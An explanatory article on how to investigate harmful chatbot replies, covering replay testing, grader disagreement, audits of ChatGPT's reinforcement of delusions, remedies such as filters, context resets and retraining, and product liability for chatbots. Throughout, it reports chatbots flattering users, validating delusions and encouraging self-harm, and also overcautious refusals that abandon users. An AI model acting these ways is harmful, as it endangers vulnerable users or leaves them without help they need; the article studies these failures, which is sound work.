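*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics have a place in the study of software failures, which some people deny. A conventional program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, but the inputs may arrive at random, and then the failures do too. In chatbots, sampling adds a second source of chance. If the random draw were treated as part of the input, a chatbot would resemble conventional software, apart from small rounding differences.

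In *What do we know about software reliability?*, Ladkin (2020) calls putting probabilities on systematic failures controversial and says the standard deliberately avoids it. The standard instead describes in non-numerical terms how suitable a component is for a safety function. That would be a poor choice for chatbots, because the company can replay a conversation hundreds of times at little cost and use the differences between the resulting rates to tell the causes apart.

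In this field, a program that engineers change after a dangerous failure counts as a new item rather than a repaired one, so its record starts again from zero. The same is true of an updated chatbot, so a low harm rate in the new version is no evidence that the old one had a low rate.

### What a fixed transcript leaves out

Replay holds the user's messages constant, which makes the conditions comparable but limits what an investigator can learn. In the invented incident, the investigator can measure how often the chatbot praises the skipped dose at turn 12. But if the chatbot had objected, the woman might have argued, closed the app or called her doctor. The transcript does not show how she would have responded, so no number of replays can establish whether a better reply at turn 12 would have kept her out of hospital.

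A second model can play the user, as in several studies of long conversations, but then the result depends on how that model behaves. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit of ChatGPT led by researchers at Princeton University, used the model Kimi K2 in this role. Its instructions were to be very trusting, to let itself be led into delusional thinking and never to end the conversation, whereas real users can leave. In one conversation, the simulated user accepted advice to call a crisis line, then kept chatting as if from an ambulance and later from the hospital, and ChatGPT responded as though this were plausible.

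### When graders disagree

Someone also has to decide which replies are harmful, and graders can disagree. In the Princeton audit, two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for eight behaviours. Agreement between the two humans on whether a behaviour was present, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73 for referring the user to help, 0.48 for reinforcing a delusion, 0.20 for sycophancy and 0.13 for harmful advice, the category that matters most in many incidents. When scoring the strength of the behaviours, each human agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other human.

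Kirgis and colleagues think graders would agree more often if they had more training and the categories overlapped less. Their graders often disagreed about the label rather than about whether anything was wrong. For example, one would mark a passage as harmful advice or escalation, and the other would mark it as reinforcing a delusion. The audit's main results were the same whichever grader the team used, because they rest on large differences averaged over many replies. An investigation of one incident has no such average to rely on, so a grading error matters more.

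Suppose a grader catches 80 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. A true harm rate of 40 percent would appear as 35 percent, which would hardly change the conclusion. But a true rate of zero would appear as 5 percent, or about 15 false flags in 300 replays, and a random error would look like a recurring problem. When the count is low, people should therefore read every flagged reply, without knowing which condition it came from.

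### The Princeton audit

Outsiders may not even be testing the product that the user had. Most researchers reach a commercial model through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly, but nearly all users talk to ChatGPT through the website or an app. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether the two behave alike.

The test conversations began with 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark for delusional conversations. Five messages suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracy theories, and four opened looser discussions, for instance about AI consciousness. Each message was used with both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, once on the website and once through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each, or 1,120 replies.

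For the website tests, research assistants copied each message by hand between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT. They used new paid accounts and ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation could not influence the next. For the API tests, the team used the two endpoints (the addresses that software sends requests to) that OpenAI offers for its ChatGPT models. OpenAI says the GPT-5 endpoint points to the version currently used in ChatGPT.

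The graders rated the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances. The table gives the average total strength per reply, based on the human graders' ratings.

| Behaviour | 4o, API | 4o, website | 5, API | 5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
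| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o scored 1.7 times as high for negative behaviours through the API as on the website, and through the API it hardly ever referred the user to help. ChatGPT-5 did somewhat worse on the website. Each group had only 14 conversations, but the difference for ChatGPT-4o is still too large to put down to chance, while the one for ChatGPT-5 could be due to chance. Whether or not the ChatGPT-5 difference is real, an outsider who has only API results cannot adjust them by a fixed factor to match the website.

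The interface used for testing could change the diagnosis. Through the API, ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated strongly from the first turns. On the website, it did both less at first but reached similar levels after about turn 15. One research assistant noted that it had recommended professional help early on and then, around turn 7, "switched and started to escalate rapidly". The API results alone would suggest a disposition, while the website results look more like drift. The simulated user's messages also changed over the 20 turns, so the audit cannot show that conversation length caused the rise.

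On the website, ChatGPT-5 did better than ChatGPT-4o, with less than a third of its negative score. The two referred users to help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased until near the end, when the simulated user was usually deeper in the delusion. An average over the whole conversation would have hidden this difference in timing. ChatGPT-5 was still more likely to flatter the user than to push back.

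The researchers could not determine why the website and the API differed. The possible causes they list include differences in fine-tuning, system prompts, tools and safety filters. OpenAI had also said that it might route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, but the researchers found no indication that this happens through the API.

Finally, the audit compared results from the same endpoints on two dates. SpiralBench's creators had tested them in mid-August 2025, and the Princeton team tested them through the API in early October. GPT-5 graded the same 14 scenarios from both dates. By its grades, the GPT-5 endpoint went from about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour to a similarly large excess of positive behaviour. The human graders, who scored only the October conversations, found a smaller imbalance of about 2.6 to 1.

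The results for ChatGPT-4o were roughly the same on both dates. A change in the test procedure should have affected both models, so it is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI had probably changed the model behind the GPT-5 endpoint, possibly with the update for mental-health conversations that it reported that October, but the audit could not confirm this. An investigator who replayed an August incident in October, using an endpoint with the same name, could have cleared the August model based on responses from its replacement.

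The study is small. It covers two chatbots and 20-turn conversations, and it uses a simulated user that the team did not calibrate against real users. It also could not test stored memories, which the researchers suspect make delusions worse. These limits weaken its estimates of how often ChatGPT misbehaves much more than they weaken its finding that the interface and the date can change the result.

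### A failure to reproduce

Character.AI lets people talk to AI-generated characters, including fictional heroes and romantic partners. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026 and released an unredacted complaint in October. Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* that the complaint describes chatbots that in 2025 insulted a user's appearance and recommended starvation, and encouraged another user who was considering self-harm. The circumstances of these chats are unclear. Separately, a user complained to the company in March 2025 that a chatbot had turned aggressive and told them to throw themselves off a bridge.

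The next day, Oberoi (2026) wrote in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that he had tried the platform and could not replicate any of this behaviour. He added that the company had since introduced new safety measures. He did not present his test as a rebuttal, but a reader might still take it for one.

The product had changed a great deal in the meantime. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint notes that Character.AI announced it would remove open-ended chats for users under 18 from 24 November 2025. According to *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026), the company also made a model called PipSqueak 3 the default for new chats from 28 September 2026 and moved two older models to a "Legacy" menu. If Oberoi opened a new chat shortly before his article of 9 October, he was probably testing a model less than two weeks old.

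He also lacked the original conversations and the instructions for the characters involved, and his article does not give the number of attempts. Even with the right model and transcript, a few attempts would prove little. If the harm rate were 5 percent, ten attempts would all be harmless 60 percent of the time. Ten harmless replies rule out only rates above about 26 percent.

A successful reproduction would have been far more informative, because it would have shown that the behaviour still existed in October 2026. The failure to reproduce the behaviour could mean that it was a random error in 2025, that it came from a disposition a later model no longer has, or that a safeguard now masks that disposition. It could also mean that the complaint leaves out something important about how the chats came about.

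A fair test would need the model that wrote the 2025 replies, which may soon be hard to obtain. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and said it would wind down the platform if it found no suitable buyer, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company offered its models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or licence. On 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform and its AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Replaying the 2025 conversations now depends on which old model versions and logs the company kept and whether the new owner preserves them.

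## Which remedy fits which cause?

Once an investigator has established why a chatbot gave a harmful reply, the company can choose a repair that addresses that cause. A repair aimed at a different cause may change very little. Filters check finished replies, session limits restrict the context, and retraining changes the model's weights.

### Filters, extra draws and lower temperature

An output filter is a program that checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks any that look harmful. It suits random error because the model can generate another reply, which will almost certainly be harmless. The filter adds some delay and sometimes blocks harmless replies. If one reply in a million is harmful and the filter wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, it blocks about a thousand harmless replies for every harmful one.

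A company can also have the model generate several replies and show the user only the best. If each of n replies has a probability p of being harmful, and the replies are independent, the chance that all n are harmful is pⁿ. With four replies, that is one in 100 million when p is 1 percent, but 66 percent when p is 90 percent. Generating four replies takes about four times as much computing as generating one.

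The result depends heavily on the program that picks the reply. In the invented case of the woman with a heart condition, 42 percent of replies endorsed her plan to stop taking her tablets. If the program always ranked these harmful replies last, she would see one only when all four draws endorsed the plan, which happens 3 percent of the time. If it always ranked them first, she would see one whenever any of the four did, which happens 89 percent of the time. Reward models sometimes give agreeable replies higher scores, so this method can make sycophancy worse.

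Lowering the temperature takes no extra computation, though it makes replies less varied. But in Broadwater's tests, most failures remained even at a temperature of zero. None of these methods changes what the model has learned. If nearly every sampled reply validates a delusion, choosing among several will rarely yield a better one, and lowering the temperature makes the validating replies even more common.

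### Changing what the model reads

Remedies for drift mostly act on the context. A session limit, like Bing's early turn cap, clears it after a fixed number of turns. But the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured began around the second reply, so a limit short enough to prevent it would rule out conversation. A break reminder acts on the user instead. If the user returns to the same chat an hour later, the model reads the same history and has the same harm rate. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* summarises Adler's advice, which includes nudging users into new chats, and this changes the context.

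Restating the instructions is cheaper than clearing the history, but it seems to work badly. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two factual benchmarks. A simulated user insisted on a wrong answer with growing force, and Shnaidman then tried different repairs. The main measure was

Δ = p(wrong answer after the repair) − p(wrong answer in a clean context).

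A repair counted as successful for a model and benchmark only if Δ was within 0.025 of zero and four other measures, including accuracy, were close to their clean values.

| Repair | Successes out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Ask the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| Have the user withdraw the claim | 2 |
| Give a reset instruction at system level | 2 |
| Ask the model to verify its answer | 3 |
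| Replace the history with a neutral summary | 11 |
| Rebuild the facts of the task | 12 |
| Delete or cut off the history | 14 |

Some remedies fail the strict criterion but still partly succeed. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 10 percent in a clean context, 93 percent under pressure and 11 percent after a simple request to ignore the pressure. On the other benchmark, Mistral-7B's probability rose from 9 to 92 percent under pressure and fell only to 75 percent after the request. In the five cases with the most persistent effects, Δ fell from 0.46 to 0.28 when Shnaidman deleted the stronger turns from the history, and reached zero only when all the pressure was gone.

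The experiment used factual questions and scripted pressure, so the numbers do not carry over to a person in crisis. The histories also contained the models' own wrong answers, and the experiment cannot separate their influence from the user's. But the pattern agrees with replays of delusional conversations, which suggest that bad material keeps influencing a model as long as it stays in the context.

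Adding reliable evidence, without deleting anything, raised average accuracy to 93 percent, compared with 37 percent after a simple reset. But Shnaidman built that evidence from the benchmark's answers, and a chatbot talking to someone with a delusion has no answer key.

Stored memories can undo the benefit of a new session. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models gave in to misconceptions that simulated users had expressed in an earlier conversation. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without any context, it switched to the user's wrong view 5.7 percent of the time when it read the earlier chat in full, and 41.2 percent of the time when it read only what Mem0, a commercial memory system, had extracted from that chat. Mem0 tended to keep the user's opinions and lose the assistant's objections.

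The team then tried three repairs on Mem0. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions cut the rate from 41.0 to 26.5 percent. Including the assistant's side of the conversation cut it to 20.3 percent, and replacing the extracted memories with a prose summary cut it to 12.8 percent. The summaries had no way of reconciling old and new information, so Bensal and colleagues do not recommend them as a finished product.

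Another drawback of clearing the context is that, in a crisis, it deletes any earlier hint of suicide from the user along with the chatbot's bad concessions. OpenAI's "safety summaries" address this by carrying signs of risk forward. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without the summaries, so they don't seem to make those chats much worse for ordinary users. But the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out most delusional spirals.

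A monitor that scores the whole conversation can catch a pattern that no single message reveals. According to Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore and colleagues recommend such filters but acknowledge that privacy concerns could be an obstacle. Somebody also has to decide what happens when the monitor flags a conversation.

### Telling the model how the user is doing

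One option is to pass the monitor's estimate to the model. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated users built from real Reddit histories. They found 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. The comparison group had posted about subjects like cooking and physics and never in the mental-health forums. After the researchers sorted both groups into strata with similar language and activity, 18,596 people remained in the comparison group.

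GPT-5-nano simulated each user by imitating the style of five of their posts in replies of one to three sentences. Each of the 3,500 conversations started from a post by the user and ran for 34 turns with GPT-5, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model or a Qwen model of the same size.

The researchers trained a classifier on 1,500 posts from the delusion-related forums and 1,500 from the others. Its output, DelusionScore, is the estimated probability that a text is delusion-related. They scored each message from the simulated user. In the last condition, the chatbot's prompt also included the score of the user's latest message and an instruction to respond accordingly. The table gives the average change in score per turn.

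| Chatbot | Delusion-related users | Comparison users | Delusion-related users, chatbot told the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
| Llama 8B | +0.018 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Qwen 8B | +0.020 | −0.012 | −0.017 |

The sample conversations contain 17 messages from each side, so each of the 34 "turns" is apparently one message. If the slope of 0.021 applies to the user's 17 messages, it adds up to about a third of the scale over a conversation. The increase was strongest when users doubted that reality was genuine.

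In one sample, a user imagines running a café and comes to feel that he is remembering it. GPT-5 tells him that it sounds like memory rather than fantasy, and his score rises from 0.42 to 0.90. When GPT-5 is given the score, it points out that an idea can feel more certain because it keeps coming back, and his score falls to 0.21.

Lowering the temperature hardly helped. With Qwen, the score still rose by 0.017 per turn at a temperature of 0.3, compared with 0.020 at a temperature of 1, so random sampling explains little of the rise. The score also rose in conversations of 20 and 50 turns, but it fell at every length when Qwen was told the score.

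The evidence for growth is weaker than it looks in the main table. Without the matching, the slope for delusion-related users was −0.001 with GPT-5, +0.014 with Llama and +0.004 with Qwen. Average scores were higher in that analysis, which left less room for a rise, but the result still depends on the method of comparison.

The intervention has a different weakness, because the same score both guided the chatbot and measured its success. Two annotators also judged whether the language in 100 conversations was becoming less delusional, and their labels matched the condition 88 percent of the time. This agreement supports using the score to measure language, but a chatbot could lower the score by changing the subject without weakening the belief. Shimgekar and colleagues warn against reading a lower score as a weaker delusion. A simulated user may also follow the chatbot's lead more readily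 than a person who is convinced.

The study did not compare the score with a plain warning that the user might be delusional, so the number may be unnecessary. Still, the intervention needs only one extra line in the prompt and no retraining, so it is a good candidate for a trial with clinicians. Such a trial would have to address consent, because the score is a guess about a person's mental state.

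### Changing the model

If a model gives in to pressure too readily, the lasting fix is to train it on long dialogues in which the right reply is to hold firm. The closest thing to a measurement of this effect comes from Opus 4.7. After Anthropic trained it on simulated pushback, its rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships halved, though other changes may have contributed.

A disposition that appears in the first reply also calls for a change in training, starting with what it rewards. After a failure like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, a company can make users' ratings count for less or add a penalty for unwarranted agreement. Changing the system prompt is quicker, but it leaves the tendency in the model's weights.

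The best published figures on retraining come from OpenAI, which worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on an update to GPT-5. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the versions of 15 August and 3 October 2025 on deliberately difficult conversations. The score for following OpenAI's rules rose from 0.273 to 0.926 in conversations about mental health, from 0.507 to 0.976 in those about emotional reliance, and from 0.874 to 0.933 in those where users expressed an intent to harm themselves. It fell from 0.933 to 0.925 in conversations about extremism.

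OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fall short, which means that 20 to 35 percent of the earlier failures remained. heise online's *ChatGPT* misread this as more than 20 percent of all replies still falling short. Gains of this size are hard to attribute to chance, but OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's caution that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

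Evaluations before launch can stop a bad disposition from reaching users if a poor result blocks the release. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy in April 2025. After the October update, it planned to add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its safety tests. Launch tests suit dispositions because common failures are easy to measure. About 700 replies from each version give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in sycophancy from 10 to 15 percent, whereas a one-in-a-million failure would take millions of replies to detect.

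### The retirement of GPT-4o

Withdrawing a model is the bluntest remedy for a disposition. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

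OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over style, but it gave no safety reason. However, To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal report, cites people briefed on the decision as saying that officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. The report adds that GPT-4o remained sycophantic after the rollback of April 2025. If so, the tendency existed before the update, so undoing the update could not remove it.

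Some users objected to losing a companion and others to losing a tool. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the August protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described relying on it, often for work. Many were angry that they had no choice, and posts about lost choice were linked to demands for users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reflect the views of committed protesters rather than those of users in general.

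Users objected again in 2026. More than 20,000 people signed *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, a petition for a "Legacy Access" setting, and similar appeals. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a psychologist who said that some users could grieve as they would for a friend.

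The accounts of grateful users deserve weight, but these users came forward because the model had helped them. Like the logs of harmed users, their accounts do not show how often the model helped or harmed people. The same disposition may cause both the help and the harm, since a model that readily affirms people can comfort a lonely user and encourage a deluded one.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automatic judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could be due to chance. The score for recognizing crises rose from 8.41 to 9.20 and became more consistent. But the score for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28, and in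 a conversation about panic attacks it fell from 9.68 to 7.64.

A replacement can therefore fix one tendency and worsen another. The users may still be right about warmth, because the study's judge may not measure what they valued. The study also used the API, and GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5, so subscribers may have noticed differences it could not detect.

Withdrawal was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o stayed available through the API, and some users set up their own versions that way. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the API's copy of the later ChatGPT version on 17 February, and the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. As a result, outside investigators could no longer replay a conversation from spring 2025 on the version of GPT-4o used in it.

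### Two wrong labels

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day from people who describe a dangerous delusion, and validates the delusion in 60 percent of its replies. After one incident, the company blames random error and installs a filter that screens for threats, insults and suicide methods.

Replies that validate a delusion sound kind, so the filter catches only 600 of the 6,000 harmful replies each day. The system replaces these with new replies from the same model, and 360 of the replacements also validate the delusion. Users still receive 5,760 harmful replies a day, a reduction of 4 percent, while the company's records show 600 successful blocks. A stricter filter could catch all 6,000, but it would block most of the chatbot's replies to these users. Retraining that cut the rate of harmful replies to 6 percent would leave 600 a day.

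The opposite mistake is to retrain a model because of a random error. Suppose another service gives 10 million replies a day, of which one in a million is threatening, and a regulator orders retraining after a screenshot of one spreads. Even if retraining removes all ten daily threats, it may also make the model refuse more harmless requests. If it refuses one more in a thousand, about 10,000 people a day get a worse answer. A filter that caught 90 percent of the threats and wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would stop nine of the ten threats. It would also flag about 1,000 harmless replies a day, which the model could regenerate.

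Retraining can also create a new tendency, as OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did. But the company should replay the conversation before choosing a filter instead, because an average rate of one in a million can include a rare kind of conversation in which half the replies are threats. In that case, retraining would be the right remedy.

### Defences in layers

A company often has to act before it knows the cause, but it can combine several defences. A filter may stop a random error and a fresh context may stop drift while engineers investigate the model. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) lists training to recognise talk of self-harm, automatic blocking of replies, referrals to hotlines, and human review when a user might harm others.

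If three layers each miss 20 percent of harmful replies and their misses are independent, only 0.8 percent get past all three. If they all miss the same replies, for example because none of them detects a particular euphemism for suicide, 20 percent get through. Layers therefore help most when they work in different ways.

Remedies can also hide the cause. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that sends sensitive messages to another model, even if the user has chosen GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that this happens "on a per-message basis" and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. Someone reading a transcript that shows only the user's chosen model could therefore credit GPT-4o with a careful reply that GPT-5 wrote.

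A filter creates a similar problem if the company saves only the reply the user saw. The product's harm rate falls, but nobody learns whether the model is still producing harmful drafts. The disposition may resurface when a business uses the same model without the filter. To prevent this, the company should record which model wrote each draft, what the draft said and what each layer did with it. Investigators can then replay the conversation with the layers switched off one at a time.

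### When the repair goes too far

Every remedy can also make a chatbot less useful to the people it should protect. A strict session limit may end a conversation just after someone has admitted to suicidal thoughts. A cautious filter may replace a sympathetic answer with a standard refusal. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it acknowledged that ChatGPT still gave unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses", and promised improvements.

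*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) argues that repeatedly reminding users they are talking to a machine could harm those who get meaningful support from a chatbot. The paper does not measure this harm, but the possibility is a good reason to test how users respond before showing everyone the same notice.

Counting only harmful replies would reward over-correction, because a chatbot that answered every sad message with only a phone number would get a perfect score. In the *DelusionEval* replays, the small Qwen model did little harm but hardly ever discouraged self-harm. Tests should therefore also count replies that abandon the user.

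A chatbot can respond in ways that fall between full compliance and refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial or general answers when the details could be dangerous, a method it calls safe completions. With a suicidal user, a chatbot can decline to discuss methods, ask whether the person is safe now, help them reach someone they trust, and keep talking while they do.

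## How does the classification affect liability and disclosure?

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, divides product defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like one cracked bottle from a sound production line. It has a design defect if the design is unreasonably dangerous, like a bottle whose cap tends to fly off. The third kind is failure to warn, where the seller does not tell buyers about a danger they could have avoided. Courts often apply strict liability to defective products, so the injured person need not prove carelessness.

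Random error, disposition and drift do not correspond neatly to manufacturing defects, design defects and failure to warn. One threat among millions of harmless replies does resemble a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, but it does not depart from the chatbot's design. Everyone who uses a given version talks to the same weights, and the company chose to draw the replies at random, so the design always gave the threat some probability. A bottler can remove the defect by throwing away the cracked bottle, whereas the chatbot will have the same chance of producing the threat tomorrow.

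Serving faults fit the definition of a manufacturing defect better than replies that only break the company's written policy. When some of Anthropic's servers corrupted Claude's output, users on those servers received something the model would not otherwise have written, while users on other servers got the intended product. California courts ask, among other things, whether a product differs from the manufacturer's intended result, and a lawyer could argue that the written policy defines that result. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids encouraging self-harm, so any reply that does so would then be a manufacturing defect. But the same would be true of a chatbot that encouraged self-harm in half of all crisis conversations, and few failures would still count as design defects.

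The lawyers suing OpenAI seem to agree. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) allege design defects and failure to warn, and bring each claim under both strict liability and negligence. Neither alleges a manufacturing defect, and none of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026) does either.

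A random error can still be evidence of a defective design. Florida applies the usual tests of whether a product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, whether its dangers outweigh its benefits, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Suppose one reply in a million is a threat, and a cheap filter would stop nine out of ten threats while rejecting very few harmless replies. A court could reasonably find the product defective without the filter. If only one reply in a trillion were a threat, the argument for a defect would be much weaker.

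Drift also raises questions about the product's design, because the company decides how long a conversation can run and what stays in the context. But warnings are especially well suited to drift, because a user can respond by opening a new chat.

| Cause | Tempting match | More promising legal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Manufacturing defect | Design defect, if a reasonable safeguard would have lowered the rate |
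| Drift | Failure to warn | Failure to warn, or design defect if the company could have managed the context better |
| Disposition | Design defect | Design defect, and failure to warn once the company knew or could have known |
| Serving fault | Random error, and so nobody's fault | Manufacturing defect |

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability requires a product, and chatbot companies argue that they provide a service. The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 the court allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order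 does not establish what caused Setzer's death.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character.AI argued in Garcia that its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good. The court held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. Earlier courts had refused to treat the content of violent video games as a product, but a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as one in a case where the plaintiff alleged that the app had distracted a driver who then hit him.

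Garcia complained about both content (the characters' remarks about suicide) and design (the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms). The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", so a claim can cover an injury caused by words if the defect lies in the app.

This distinction could make the cause of a reply legally important. A single harmful sentence that almost never recurs looks like an expression. If a model regularly validates delusions in replays and in other users' logs, the plaintiff has a much better case that the product is at fault. This extends the reasoning of the Garcia court, which did not discuss sampling or training in these terms.

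The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. The court let them raise the users' rights but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. It cited Justice Barrett of the US Supreme Court, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves moderation to a language model. A company that calls a reply an accident of sampling may find it awkward to defend the same reply as expression. The issue is also contested in a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

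*Garcia* is one trial court's preliminary ruling, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court could review it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope. In a social-media case in March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but the court would not extend product liability to those features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to claim negligence as well as product liability.

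California's courts are now handling many of the claims against OpenAI together. The coordination order of February 2026 covers twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One is Allan Brooks's, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* explains that the cases arise from GPT-4o and share questions of law and fact. If a disposition caused the harm, the same training records and test results would be relevant to every plaintiff, but the cases would have much less in common if each harmful reply were an independent random error. The order does not decide which explanation is correct or whether ChatGPT is a product.

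### Would a different design have spared this user?

A plaintiff must also connect the defect to the injury. In most civil cases, the standard is that the connection is more likely than not. Replays can help, because they measure how often a different design would have avoided the harmful reply. If the harm rate is p₀ with the original design and p₁ with the alternative, the share of harmful replies that the alternative avoids is

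(p₀ − p₁) / p₀.

In the invented case of the woman with a heart condition, the investigator ran 200 replays in each test condition. With the exact record, 42 percent of replies endorsed her plan to stop taking her tablets.

| Change | Harm rate after the change | Share of harmful replies avoided | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction to be encouraging | 27% | 36% | 15 to 51% |
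| Make the chatbot's earlier praise neutral | 15% | 64% | 48 to 75% |
| Use the previous model version | 10% | 76% | 63 to 85% |

Some courts in toxic chemical cases have asked whether exposure at least doubled the risk, which corresponds to a share above 50 percent. By that standard, the woman would have a weak case against the system prompt alone but a strong one against this version of the model. The previous version would also be an example of a reasonable alternative design, since the company had already built and sold it.

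The formula counts only the fall in the harm rate, so it doesn't credit a design change for harmless replies that would have occurred by chance. Even with no change to the design, a second reply would have been harmless 58 percent of the time. A plaintiff who compared the actual reply with one new reply from an altered model could therefore appear to show that a change with no effect would probably have helped.

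These figures are only part of the proof, because they concern the chatbot's reply and the woman might have stopped taking her tablets whatever it said. California courts often ask whether a defect was a "substantial factor" in the harm, a test that can be easier to meet when several causes contributed. A judge would also have to accept that the replay matched the original conditions.

### What the company knew

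A plaintiff can win a strict-liability claim for a design defect without proving that the company knew about it. Knowledge matters more for negligence, failure to warn and punitive damages. In *Garcia*, the court found that the defendants plausibly owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. It pointed to the many allegations that they had known about the dangers.

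In October 2025, the Raine family amended its complaint to put more weight on what OpenAI knew. The original complaint accused the company of rushing GPT-4o to market without enough testing. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, the family's lawyers say that the new evidence moves the legal theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". According to Ostrovsky, the family will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them, and could win higher damages if it succeeds.

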